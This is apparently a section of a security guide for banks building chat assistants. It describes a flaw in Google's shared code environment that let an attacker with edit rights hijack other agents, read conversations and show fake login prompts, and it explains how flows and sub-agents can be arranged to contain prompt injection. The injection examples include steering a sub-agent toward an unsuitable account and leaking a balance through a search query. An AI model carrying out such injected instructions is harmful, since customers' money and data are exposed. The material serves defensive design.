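
Developers can add their own Python code to playbooks. Google ran this code in an environment it managed, and all the agents in a customer's project that used the feature shared that environment. A developer's code could change the program that ran the code for all of these agents. An attacker who could edit one agent could therefore take over the others, even without permission to edit them.

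The attacker could then read conversations as they happened, send them to an outside server and make an assistant display whatever he wrote, such as a request to log in again. He could also restore the edited agent's original code while the altered program kept running. Google's logs did not record the change, and customers could not look for it themselves because they had no access to the environment.

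A command whitelist wouldn't have helped, because it restricts what a model can request and this attack didn't involve the model. A controlled slot wouldn't have helped either, because it accepts values from code on the assumption that the developer wrote the code, and in this case the attacker wrote it.

The attack required permission to edit an agent (The Hacker News, 2026), so an ordinary customer couldn't have carried it out by typing into the chat. The likely attacker was a malicious employee or someone using a developer's stolen account. Varonis, which sells security monitoring, reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Varonis knows of no attacks before the patch.

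Varonis also found that the code could connect to the internet even when a customer had set up a network boundary to keep data inside its own systems. The shared environment was outside that boundary. A company that relies on such a boundary should ask its vendor where the developers' code runs.

Companies can host CALM themselves, which gives them control of the environment but makes them responsible for updating it. On 9 October 2026, Rasa patched a flaw in how its server checked which websites could read its responses. The flaw was in a library last released in 2022. If a company had described its permitted websites with a pattern, the library could also accept an attacker's site whose address began like a permitted one. That site could then read responses meant for a logged-in user.

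Rasa strongly recommended upgrading. A second flaw, in the web server that Rasa's software uses, affects release 3.19 and earlier and can only be fixed by upgrading to 3.20 or later. Automated tests of the most important flows make it easier to install such updates quickly.

A bank can limit the damage from undiscovered flaws by keeping its payment assistant in a separate project from less sensitive ones, so that someone who can edit the branch-opening-hours bot cannot reach payments. It can also let developers' code connect only to the systems that code needs. The right to edit the code deserves as much protection as direct access to customer data, and Varonis recommends checking the logs for unusual edits. Requiring approval in the bank's own app would still stop most unauthorised payments if the chat system failed completely, though it would not stop a false login page from capturing the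 customer's password.

### Dividing work between flows and sub-agents

Goerz recommends leaving open-ended conversations to prompt-driven agents and running identity checks and payments as fixed processes. In an example from Rasa (2025), a sub-agent negotiates an appointment and the flow then handles the final confirmation. The same division works for more sensitive tasks if the sub-agent only produces a proposal and the flow determines what happens to it.

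Suppose a customer wants to move money into a savings account but doesn't know which kind to choose. A bank could arrange the task like this:

1. The flow starts only if the login code has confirmed who she is.
2. A sub-agent answers her questions and compares accounts. Its tools can only read product information, and its one exit slot accepts only the names of accounts the bank offers.
3. The flow displays the chosen account's interest rate and withdrawal limits in fixed wording.
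4. The flow asks for the amount and checks her balance.
5. She clicks a button tied to that account and amount, and the payment code moves the money.

An injection in step 2 could still make the sub-agent recommend an unsuitable account. She has a chance to notice in step 3, but the bank could still face complaints about bad advice.

The sub-agent doesn't need her balance or payee list for this. Rasa's *MCP Integration* recommends sharing only the necessary slots, and fetching passwords and access tokens at each call so that the software never stores them in slots. Filtering slots isn't enough if the assistant has already displayed her balance, because the transcript also contains it.

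A read-only tool can also leak data. If a sub-agent can search the web and has access to a customer's balance, an injection could make it put the balance in a search query sent to an outside site. It is safer to give one sub-agent the customer's data and another the web access, with no free text passing between them.

The flow may need some of the same software as the sub-agent, for example to check the balance. Rasa lets a flow call an MCP tool as an ordinary step. The developer chooses the tool and the slot that supplies each input, so no model is involved in the call. If the call fails, Rasa cancels the flow even if a payment has already gone through, so the payment code still needs protection against duplicate payments.

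For tasks that are harder to classify, a team can ask what would happen if a stranger chose all of the sub-agent's tool calls. If the sub-agent books appointments, the stranger could take every free appointment at the branch, so the booking system should limit how many each customer can hold. A single unwanted appointment seems harmless, because the customer can cancel it.
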